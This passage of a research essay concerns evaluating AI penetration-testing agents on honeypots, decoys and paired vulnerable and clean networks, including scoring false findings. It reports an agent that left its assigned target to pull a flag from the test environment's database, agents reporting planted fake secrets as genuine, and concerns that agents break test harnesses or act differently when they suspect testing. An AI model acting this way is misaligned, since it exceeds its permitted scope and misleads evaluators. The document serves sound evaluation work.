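The same two companies also tried an agent on a real security incident. A monitoring system had detected suspicious use of a customer's cloud server, but the server's public address showed only an error page. The investigators gave the agent three directories that an initial scan had found. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, mostly looking for a sophisticated flaw in those directories, and found nothing. A human investigator then ran a much broader scan and, in about five minutes, found an exposed management page that still accepted its default password.

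The existence guarantee was true in this case, because the alert was strong evidence that someone had already got in. The human relied on it too, reasoning that something had to be hidden behind the error page and that the search had been too narrow. The agent seems to have also assumed that the weakness was in the directories it had received. Being sure that a weakness exists can therefore help a searcher who looks elsewhere after failing, but hurt one who keeps trying new attacks in the same place. This is only one case, though, and the human had the advantage of watching the agent fail first.

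### Bait beside the route and bait on it

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested whether an agent would take bait when it could also reach a real weakness. The test used a small service that held invented records. A page intended for developers leaked the real key to the records. One decoy was a backup file containing a fake key. The other was an outdated interface, which generated endless new leads in one of the two versions of the service. In both versions, a small model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored the decoys, used the real key and exported the records in six requests.

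Each version had only one run, so the result shows that an agent can bypass decoys but not how often it would. The result is also little evidence of judgement, because the agent found a working route so quickly that it had no reason to look at the decoys, and a more gullible agent could have done the same.

Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with an even smaller model, 20 in each of three arrangements. The model exported the records in all 20 sessions with the real leak in place and in none of the 20 with the leak removed. In the third arrangement, Ghifiardi replaced the leaked key with a fake one. The model used the fake key in 19 of the 20 sessions, and the service cut off its access each time.

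A decoy tests judgement only if the agent could have found some evidence that it was fake. The model had no obvious way to tell that the key was fake without trying it, and trying the key was the right move in the sessions with a real leak, so using it was not necessarily a misjudgement. An agent playing a legitimate user made a clearer mistake in a later trial. It had the correct key in its instructions, but it used the fake one it found on the service and lost its access.

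### Effort spent on honeypots

Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, measured how much an agent spends on decoys. Their network had 20 hosts, of which 12 were genuine and vulnerable and eight were honeypots. The agent, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, had between $1 and $5 to spend on model use. The researchers compared three ways of spending it:

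- The agent picks a host at random for each attempt.
- The agent divides the money equally between the hosts.
- The agent screens out suspicious hosts, ranks the rest, and checks again once it has got into one.

With a $1 budget, each method confirmed an average of 0.3 genuine hosts over three runs. With $5, the screening method confirmed 3.7, compared with 3.0 for equal division and 2.3 for random choice. The screening step identified half the honeypots and rejected no genuine hosts. The second check reduced the average amount wasted after entering a honeypot from $0.50 to $0.04. That figure probably overstates how well the check works, because it relied on a difference in network settings that the researchers had built in between the genuine hosts and the honeypots, and real decoys may not differ so clearly from real machines.

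With a $5 budget, all three methods spent less than 5% of the money on honeypots. The agent could break into at most four of the 12 genuine hosts, so it had many chances to waste money on real machines that were too difficult.

The most important part of the method was a rule that lowered a host's rank as the agent spent more on it. Without this rule, the number of confirmed hosts at $5 fell from 3.7 to 0.3. The agent also spent nothing on honeypots, but only because it got stuck on other hosts and never reached one. This version would have received a top score on a test that measured only resistance to bait, which is a good reason to measure separately whether an agent gives up on hosts where it is stuck.

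### What deceived agents report

A decoy can end up in an agent's report even if the agent puts little effort into it. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, had a language model read the source code of vulnerable web applications and plan fake pages and fake secrets for them. When a visitor interacted with a decoy or attacked in certain ways, software sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions.

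Across 120 tasks with these defences, ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine 30 times. In 20 of those cases it had no working attack, so the bait alone produced the false finding. In another seven runs it recorded a fake secret but expressed doubt about it, usually after noticing that the application behaved inconsistently.

Recognising one decoy did not always make ARTEX suspicious of others. In five runs, it called one item a decoy or trap but presented another planted secret as genuine in the same report. In one of these runs, it worked out from a failed login that a leaked administrator password was fake. It still reported a secret key from the same file, although a careful investigator would have distrusted everything in it.

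Opus 4.8 never submitted a fake secret in 80 runs with the defences. Roh and colleagues do not attribute the difference between Opus 4.8 and ARTEX to any one factor, so the result does not establish that Opus 4.8 has better judgement. The two attackers used different harnesses and instructions, and the researchers collected their answers differently. Opus 4.8 wrote its answer to a file, while for ARTEX the researchers had to extract a value from its findings, report or command output.

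The redirection also lets an evaluator distinguish an agent's skill from its success against the real application. In the runs with the defences, ARTEX never compromised a real application, but in about half of those runs its attack worked on the isolated copy. An evaluator who checked only the real application would record these runs as failures and could underestimate how well ARTEX can attack.

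### What a warning changes

The best evidence on warnings comes from studies of people. *The Tularosa Study* (2019) gave professional attackers a simulated company network, and varied whether the network contained decoys and whether the attackers were warned that it might. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results of 123 participants. Everyone faced 50 real machines, and those in the decoy groups also faced 50 decoys, which looked real in a scan but could not be successfully attacked.

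| Group | People | Successful attacks reported, average | Detected attempts to use a well-known flaw on real machines, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Participants made less progress when there were decoys, and a warning did not help. Among those who faced decoys, the warned group aimed their main attack tool at an average of 3.4 decoys, compared with 1.7 for the unwarned group. They also touched their first decoy sooner, after 12 minutes rather than 21. The researchers think the warning led people to look for the deception. Fewer warned participants tried to log in to a decoy (11, compared with 22), but the researchers interpret this as slower progress rather than successful avoidance. Only one expert correctly identified any decoys,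 and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

People who had not been warned made a different mistake, tending to blame themselves or their tools when an attack on a decoy failed, and then try again. Their screens showed 3,015 failure messages for one common attack, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other groups. By the end of the day, equal numbers of them called the network secure and insecure, although the researchers had deliberately left several real machines unpatched. Decoys can therefore lead a searcher to miss real vulnerabilities and report that there are none, as well as to report false ones.

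In the group that was warned about decoys but had none, some participants blamed decoys anyway. One wrote that the network "was filled with deception" and described spending most of the day on false trails. This group's averages did not differ significantly from those of the group with neither decoys nor a warning, so the evidence that a false warning impedes attackers is only anecdotal. Still, a warning could give a searcher an excuse for failure that has nothing to do with the search.

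*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that had been told they might be facing a honeypot and could leave if they thought so. The honeypots imitated 16 web applications, using a language model to generate the responses. On average, the agents recognised these honeypots only 24% of the time, though they recognised simpler ones far more often. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, reported honeypots more often than the other agents, but it also mistook many real applications for honeypots. Its apparent success at spotting decoys may therefore have been mostly general suspicion, which would make it abandon real targets too.

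The warning had mixed effects on agents' success at attacking real, vulnerable applications. Anthropic's Claude Code succeeded in 92.5% of runs without the warning and 98.8% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a simpler harness improved from 55% to 68.8%. Gemini CLI and Gemini 3 Flash each dropped by less than three percentage points.

Vero and colleagues also instructed some honeypots to convince the agent that the application could not be hacked. Agents sent these honeypots an average of 102 requests, up from 79, and recognised them more often. A target's assurance that there is nothing to find may therefore prolong a search, perhaps because an attacker has little reason to trust it. An evaluator's warning in the task prompt would be more credible.

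Roh and colleagues cite research in which prompting made agents good at recognising honeypots. But a prompt is not always enough. Both attackers had instructions to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts, and ARTEX still reported the fake secrets. Other wording may work better. Anyone comparing how two agents handle decoys should give them the same warning, or the result may reflect the prompts rather than the agents.

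### Why distractors leave the guarantee in place

An agent can face dozens of distractors and still be sure that an exploitable flaw exists. Mai and colleagues describe a target that may or may not have such a flaw, but all of their hosts have one. On a host with eight services, an agent that correctly ruled out seven would know that the last was vulnerable, however secure it looked. On a real network, a machine that is not a honeypot may be secure, but in the network of Xie and colleagues every such machine is vulnerable, so recognising the honeypots is enough to identify the vulnerable hosts.

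The existence guarantee changes what an agent should believe about its leads. Suppose an agent has ten leads and a test that exposes 80% of decoys and never rejects a real lead. It tests all ten, and the test exposes nine as decoys. If the agent knows that exactly one lead is real, it can be certain that the remaining lead is the real one.

Now suppose there was only a 50% chance that one of the ten leads was real. The remaining lead could be real, or it could be a decoy that the test missed. If one lead is real, the chance that the test exposes all nine decoys is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. If all ten are decoys, the chance that it exposes exactly nine is 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or about 27%. Exposing nine decoys is therefore twice as likely when all ten leads are decoys, so the chance that the remaining lead is real is one in three.

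Adding more decoys makes the difference larger. With 100 leads and the same test, an agent that has ruled out 99 can be certain the last one is real if it has the guarantee, but without it the chance is only about 5%. Adding decoys to make a range more realistic may therefore make elimination even more misleading as practice for a real network.

The guarantee also changes what an agent should do if its last lead turns out to be a decoy. Without the guarantee, the agent can conclude that none of the leads was real and consider reporting that it found nothing. An agent that has the guarantee must assume it made a mistake, and either retest the leads or look for one it missed. That search can spread beyond the intended target. In one of Wiz and Irregular's tests, an agent that had run out of attacks on its assigned website began to explore the test environment. It found the flag in a database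 that held information about the running agents, and submitted it.

None of these benchmarks measures how often agents reason by elimination. An agent could pass them without it, by trying everything until something works.

Evaluators can stop an agent from finding the real route by elimination if they remove that route from some networks without telling the agent which ones. Ghifiardi did this by closing the leak in 20 sessions, but measured only whether the model obtained the records, not whether it recognised that there was no way in.

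## Building and scoring an evaluation with clean targets

To test whether an agent can tell a vulnerable network from a clean one, an evaluator needs both kinds, and they should otherwise be as similar as possible. The simplest way is to build each network twice, once with the weakness and once with it repaired. For example, if the only route to the payroll database runs through an unpatched file server, the clean version has the same machines, accounts and documents, but the file server has the patch.

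Researchers have already built pairs like this outside hacking. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) includes a command-line task in which an agent must recover eleven records when only five ever existed, and a matching task that can be completed. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic way to make impossible tasks. The researchers ran several agents on solvable tasks, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. People checked 283 of these tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible, so about one in 20 still had a solution. Those agents had a fixed list of tools, whereas a network offers many more possible routes, so removing the known route is less likely to make a task impossible.

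### Checking the repair

Evaluators should attack both versions before using them. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a bug only if a known attack works on the vulnerable version and fails every time on the repaired one. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar check that also requires both versions to be built by the same method and to handle normal inputs correctly.

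Installing the official patch does not guarantee a clean target. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in JavaScript packages, lists 94 security advisories for which the attack still worked on the version marked as patched in the advisory. Some of these advisories may name the wrong version, but for two popular packages the attack worked even on the latest release. *CyberGym* (2025) describes a flaw in a mapping library that took its developers three changes to fix. Agents that received the code after the first change could still trigger the flaw.

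A clumsy repair can also reveal that a target is the clean version. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, discuss a PHP bug with two plausible repairs. Both stop the crash and pass the existing tests, but one also rejects valid inputs. An agent that noticed an ordinary feature failing could guess that someone had recently patched a flaw there. Le and colleagues therefore also run the tests that the original developers wrote for their own fix. They repeat each attack ten times because some flaws show up only occasionally.

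### Keeping the versions alike

If the clean server shows a newer software version than the vulnerable one, an agent can tell the networks apart without testing anything. Evaluators can avoid this by applying the fix and leaving the version number unchanged, as many Linux distributors do. An agent that infers flaws from version numbers alone will then report a false one on every clean copy. File dates, log entries and leftover notes can also reveal which networks are clean, so evaluators need to control those too.

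An evaluation can easily reveal by accident which targets have no planted flaw. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses a government contest for systems that find and repair software flaws. In many of the challenges, systems had to examine a recent change to a program, and eight of these challenges had no planted flaw. The changes with a planted flaw were 163 to 1,407 lines long, while those without one ran from about 3,200 lines to over a million, so a system could have separated the two groups by length alone. This did not matter to the organisers, who used the unplanted challenges to look for unknown flaws, but it would invalidate a test of whether agents recognise clean code.

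Evaluators can look for such cues by having a separate model predict a network's version from surface details alone, such as file listings and service names. If its accuracy is well above 50%, those details reveal the version.

Evaluators should also choose at random, for each run, which version the agent gets. An agent should have no memory of one version when it searches the other, since it could find the difference by comparing them. If an agent searches ten networks in a single run, the number of vulnerable ones should vary between runs. If it were always five, the agent could learn to count the ones it had found and infer whether any remained.

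### Rules for the run

The task has to let the agent either prove that a route exists or file a null report, and the harness should accept either and end the run. An instruction to "retrieve the flag" would undo this by implying that a flag exists. A better instruction is to determine whether an outsider could read the payroll database and, if so, to prove it.

The agent also needs a command to exit if the test breaks down. Exit commands have stopped some agents and not others, so evaluators should check that the command works but not rely on it. The instructions should list the systems in scope and explicitly exclude everything else.

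A null report should earn credit only if the agent wrote it. In one condition that Chen and colleagues tested, the harness, not the agent, wrote the file that recorded a decision not to proceed. A simple scorer would have credited the agent with 53 correct decisions out of 64, although the agent had written none of those files.

Containment matters even more on clean targets than on vulnerable ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that agents may find it easier to break the test environment than to solve the task, and if the target is clean, the environment may be the only thing left to break. They recommend enforcing isolation in hardware and storing the answers under separate privileges. They also suggest hiding random values, called canaries, where an honest agent has no reason to look. If a canary turns up in an agent's output, evaluators should not trust the score. Every run should stay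 off the live internet, and somebody should be able to halt it from outside.

### Three prompts

Evaluators can compare the paired networks to see how an agent responds to a weakness, but they also have to vary the prompt to see how it responds to a promise that one exists. Two versions of each network and three prompts give six conditions.

| Statement in the prompt | Vulnerable version | Clean version |
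|---|---|---|
| At least one permitted route leads to the objective | The promise is true, as on an ordinary range | The promise is false |
| There may or may not be a route | An uncertain search that can succeed | An uncertain search that should end in a null report |
| 20% of the networks in this set have a route | The same, with known odds | The same, with known odds |

The effect of the promise is the difference in results between the first two prompts on the same version of the same network. On the clean version, this difference measures how much extra searching and how many false findings and out-of-scope actions the promise causes. On the vulnerable version, it measures whether the promise helps the agent find the route. Comparing results from the vulnerable version with the promise to results from the clean version without it would mix the effect of the promise with the effect of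 the vulnerability.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used the same logic to study defenders. They ran an attacking agent on the same networks with and without an AI defender. On two of the networks, the share of flags captured fell from 100% to zero under the most effective defence, and the defender is the natural explanation for the drop.

The third prompt tests whether an agent can use a stated prevalence. With the earlier figures of a $20 hourly search cost, a weakness worth $2,000 and a discovery rate of 0.1 per hour, an agent should give up after about 8 hours if 20% of networks have a route, and after about 36 hours if 80% do. An agent that searches equally long in both cases is ignoring the stated prevalence. The prevalence given in the prompt has to be true, so evaluators need a separate set of networks for each percentage.

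The false promise is the riskiest condition and needs the strictest containment, because it deceives the agent and resembles the situations in which agents have attacked outsiders. Evaluators can leave it out if they only want to know how often an agent reports false findings, but they need it to measure how a false promise affects the agent.

### What "clean" can mean

A clean label records the result of a search, so it should have a date and describe the search. For example, a label might read, "Two testers spent 40 hours each, and three models used 50 million tokens each, looking for a route from the guest network to the payroll database. They found none." The searchers should be at least as capable as the agent under test, or the agent may find a route they missed.

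If one in ten repaired networks still has a hidden route, a search that would find 80% of such routes reduces that share to about 2%. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose a similar rule for the test environment itself. They would consider it "effectively secure" if an agent told to break it had failed after spending, say, $10,000, though they add that this is no guarantee.

The label also has to specify the attacker's objective. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), agents searched the core of a December 2025 version of Windows, and the researchers then tried the resulting attacks on the September 2026 version. In one experiment, 110 of 248 findings still crashed the newer version, but most of these were of the less serious kinds. About 54% of the findings classed as information leaks or crashes still worked, compared with 16% of those classed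 as ways to run code or gain privileges. The newer version was therefore much closer to clean for an attacker who wanted control than for one who wanted to crash it.

### When an agent finds something unplanned

Sooner or later, an agent will report a weakness that the evaluators did not know about. When Liu and colleagues tested agents on web applications, some of the extra findings were publicly known flaws that they had not listed, and others were new. GPT-5.5 with Codex found that ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other media with AI, could be made to write files outside its intended folder.

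Liu and colleagues confirmed the new flaws by hand and kept them out of the main score. Their checker gives credit only when an attack works and hits a location on their list, which they acknowledge may undercount valid alternatives. An agent that finds an unlisted flaw in a vulnerable target only loses some credit, but on a clean target the same policy would record a real discovery as a false finding and penalize the agent that searched best.

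Other tests also give credit for unplanned flaws. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) counts them as successes but records whether each flaw was planned. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the government contest also gave points for unknown flaws in its real-world software.

An evaluation with clean targets needs a scoring rule set before the first run. One such rule is to replay the attack on fresh copies of both versions, then have a person review any unclear results.

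| Result of the check | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The attack reaches the objective within the scope | Success, marked as unplanned | Becomes vulnerable |
| The flaw is real but leads nowhere, and the report admits this | Neither a success nor a false finding | Stays clean, with the marginal weakness noted |
| The flaw is real, but the report claims a route that does not exist | False finding | Stays clean |
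| The attack works only because of a mistake in the test set-up | No score | Evaluators repair the network and repeat the run |
| The agent created the flaw itself | False finding | Stays clean |
| The route leaves the scope | Out-of-scope action, with no credit | Stays clean |

Mistakes in the set-up should have their own row. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that look for flaws in real software, many false findings remained after the researchers tested the attacks on running programs. Some attacks worked only in the test environment, because the agents had missed a setting that would differ in normal use. The row for flaws the agent created comes from an invented example by Abdelnabi and colleagues, in which an agent writes a faulty testing program, sees it crash and blames the target.

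Replaying an attack on several versions helps separate planned findings from unplanned ones. Lee and colleagues run each attack on the vulnerable version, the repaired version and the latest release. An attack that works only on the vulnerable version probably uses the planned flaw. One that also works on the repaired version uses either a different flaw or a gap in the repair. A simple rule cannot distinguish these two cases, so they have a language model judge the evidence. Of the attacks the model credited, 99.1% deserved credit, and it credited 97.2% of all the attacks that deserved it.

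When a clean target becomes vulnerable, evaluators have to rescore every agent that searched it. Earlier null reports now count as misses, and earlier reports that described the vulnerable route count as successes. Conde and colleagues recommend doing this rescoring automatically whenever experts add a flaw to the list. Because both versions of the network now have a way in, evaluators should also exclude it from paired comparisons until somebody repairs it again.

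### What to measure

An agent should be scored as successful on a vulnerable target only if it demonstrates an attack. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 1,435 attempts at contest challenges. Depending on the benchmark, only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags came with evidence of a real exploit. In other cases the agent had found the flag exposed, worked it out without attacking anything, or remembered it. Requiring evidence lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed the models' ranking.

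Clean twins help to show when an agent is recalling a published solution, because it may report the old flaw in the repaired version too. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 cases in which agents had completed a supposedly impossible task, and in 91 the agent had given the answer without using any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had seen the public tasks in training.

Evaluators should report the total number of false findings on clean targets and the share of those targets affected. They should also break down false findings and missed weaknesses by type, because an average can mislead a client who cares about a particular type. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), an agent that filtered out false alarms also dismissed 22% of the real flaws. It dismissed about 1% of the flaws that let an attacker send commands to a database, but 85% of those involving weak hashing, which scrambles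 data.

Evaluators should measure how much effort an agent spends before stopping, separately for vulnerable and clean targets. The agents that Cheng and colleagues tested used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens when they carried on with an impossible task until it failed as when they recognised the problem and stopped. Runs that reach the budget limit need a separate count, because nobody knows how much longer the agent would have continued.

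The quality of a null report is harder to score. Chen and colleagues' blocked tasks each had one correct reason to stop, so they could check whether the agent gave it. Their baseline agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 cases but stopped properly, for the right reason and without inventing a result, in only 26. A clean network has no single obstacle, so the scorer has to compare the report with the log to check whether the agent tested the services it says it tested and admitted what it left out. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes measures of coverage, meaning how much of the target an agent explored.

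The paired design allows a sharper check because evaluators know where the weakness is in the vulnerable twin and can see whether the agent examined the same place in the clean one. They may also be able to replay the agent's commands on the vulnerable twin. If none of those commands would have exposed the flaw, the agent's null report on the clean target was correct only by luck.

Evaluators can also ask the agent for the probability that a route exists. A common measure of such estimates is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average of (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if a route exists and 0 if not. If 20% of the networks have a route, an agent that always answers 20% scores 0.16, and one that always answers 100% scores 0.80. A useful agent should score below 0.16, because it has searched the network. Chen and colleagues collected the estimates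 in a separate step so that the question could not affect the agent's work.

The last measure is the share of runs in which the agent acts out of scope, along with how serious each of those actions is. Comparing paired networks can show how much the missing route contributes to these actions. Anthropic's test with no solution inside the scope lacked this comparison.

### A scoring example

Suppose two agents each search ten vulnerable and ten clean targets. Agent A solves nine of the vulnerable targets but also reports a weakness on six of the clean ones. Agent B solves seven and falsely reports a weakness on one clean target. On an ordinary range, where every target is vulnerable, A would score 90% and B would score 70%.

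Now suppose that a client has 100 targets, of which 20 are vulnerable, and that both agents perform at the same rates.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True reports | 18 | 14 |
| False reports | 48 | 8 |
| Share of reports that are true | 27% | 64% |
| Weaknesses missed | 2 | 6 |
| Share of null reports that are correct | 94% | 92% |

B's reports are far more reliable, although A's null reports are slightly better. Agent A misses four fewer weaknesses but makes 40 more false reports, so it is the better choice only if a missed weakness costs more than ten times as much as a false report. If checking a false report costs $200, the break-even point is $2,000 per missed weakness. A bank that could lose millions through one missed route should choose A and pay people to check A's reports. A small firm with one overworked engineer might do better with B.

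The break-even point also depends on prevalence, the share *p* of targets that are vulnerable. A is better only if a missed weakness is more than 2.5 × (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as a false report.

| Vulnerable targets | Cost ratio above which A is better |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 10 |
| 5% | 47.5 |
| 1% | 247.5 |

Evaluators should therefore publish both error rates and let readers apply their own costs.

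Some scoring rules meant to penalize false reports would have no effect on clean targets. The contest described by Zhang and colleagues reduced a team's points on each challenge according to the accuracy of its submissions there. The reduction was negligible at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50%, and 13% at 40%. But a team has no points to lose on a challenge with nothing to find, so this rule would not penalize false reports where they are most likely. (The contest had a separate penalty for wrongly linking findings together.) To work on clean targets, a penalty for false findings has to apply across the whole set of targets or deduct a fixed amount for each false finding.

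### How many clean targets are enough

Ten clean targets are too few to estimate B's false-report rate precisely. With one false report in ten, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.3% to 45%.

An agent that makes no false reports on 30 clean targets could still have a true false-report rate close to 10%. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of no false reports on *n* independent clean targets is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 30 targets, that chance is about 4% if the true rate is 10% and 21% if it is 5%. In the earlier example with 5% prevalence, a 10% rate made 70% of the agent's reports false.

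An evaluator needs 59 clean targets without a false finding to show with 95% confidence that the false-finding rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

Repeating runs on the same targets helps less than adding targets, because runs on the same target are unlikely to be independent. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, three runs on each of ten targets give about as much information as 15 independent runs. Repeats are still useful for measuring how much an agent's behaviour varies. Conde and colleagues recommend reporting the size of a difference as well as a significance test, since a small study can easily miss a real difference.

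### What the design costs

The full design, with thirty pairs of networks, three prompts and three runs of each combination, takes 540 runs, compared with 90 for the vulnerable networks alone with one prompt. At the earlier estimate of about $9 per hour and a limit of 20 hours per run, the maximum cost rises from $16,200 to $97,200. The actual increase could be more than sixfold, because agents often finish early on vulnerable networks but may use all 20 hours on clean ones. Evaluators can save money by dropping the third prompt or running the full design on only some of the networks. Conde and colleagues suggest choosing a smaller set whose past scores closely match those from the full set, and checking the match again as agents improve.

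A second problem arises if developers use the scores to improve their agents. Chen and colleagues searched for harness changes that would make an agent better at declining blocked tasks. On customer-service tasks that the search had not used, the resulting agent completed only 28% of the feasible ones, down from 59%, and was no better at handling the blocked ones. Another search that rewarded both skills kept the completion rate at 59%. Each figure comes from one attempt at 32 tasks, so it is rough, but the drop is a good reason never to publish the clean-target score by itself.

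Agents may also learn to recognise the design. Once models have trained on descriptions of paired networks, an agent might look for signs of a recent repair instead of a way in, or behave better because it suspects its honesty is being tested. New, private networks would slow this down but add to the expense. Varying the share of clean targets would also slow it down, since an agent that knows the share is always half can use that knowledge.

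Scoring is harder to automate, too, because somebody has to review unexpected findings and compare null reports with logs. A language model can do much of this work if evaluators test it first. *Sage S2.1 Flash* describes testing scoring programs on submissions whose correct result is already known. For clean targets, those submissions should include an honest null report, a null report that claims checks the agent never made, and a convincing account of a flaw that does not exist.

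### When to plant a weakness every time

Clean targets are unnecessary if the evaluator only wants to know whether an agent can carry out an attack when one is possible. A government assessing whether a model could take over a corporate network needs vulnerable networks, and testing on clean ones would add little information about the model's maximum ability. Vulnerable targets are also enough for estimating a detection curve, comparing how well agents exploit known flaws, or checking that a new harness has not broken an old skill. An all-planted range also suits a study of opportunistic mass attacks, except for how the attacker chooses targets.

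A range where every target has a planted weakness is not enough when someone plans to act on the agent's reports. A company deciding whether to repair a server, or whether to trust a report that found nothing, needs the agent's error rates on both clean and vulnerable targets. An evaluator with a small budget could keep the existing range for measuring skill and add repaired copies of a few dozen networks, using one prompt that does not state that a weakness exists. This would not isolate the effect of the existence guarantee, but it would reveal an agent that reports a weakness almost everywhere.
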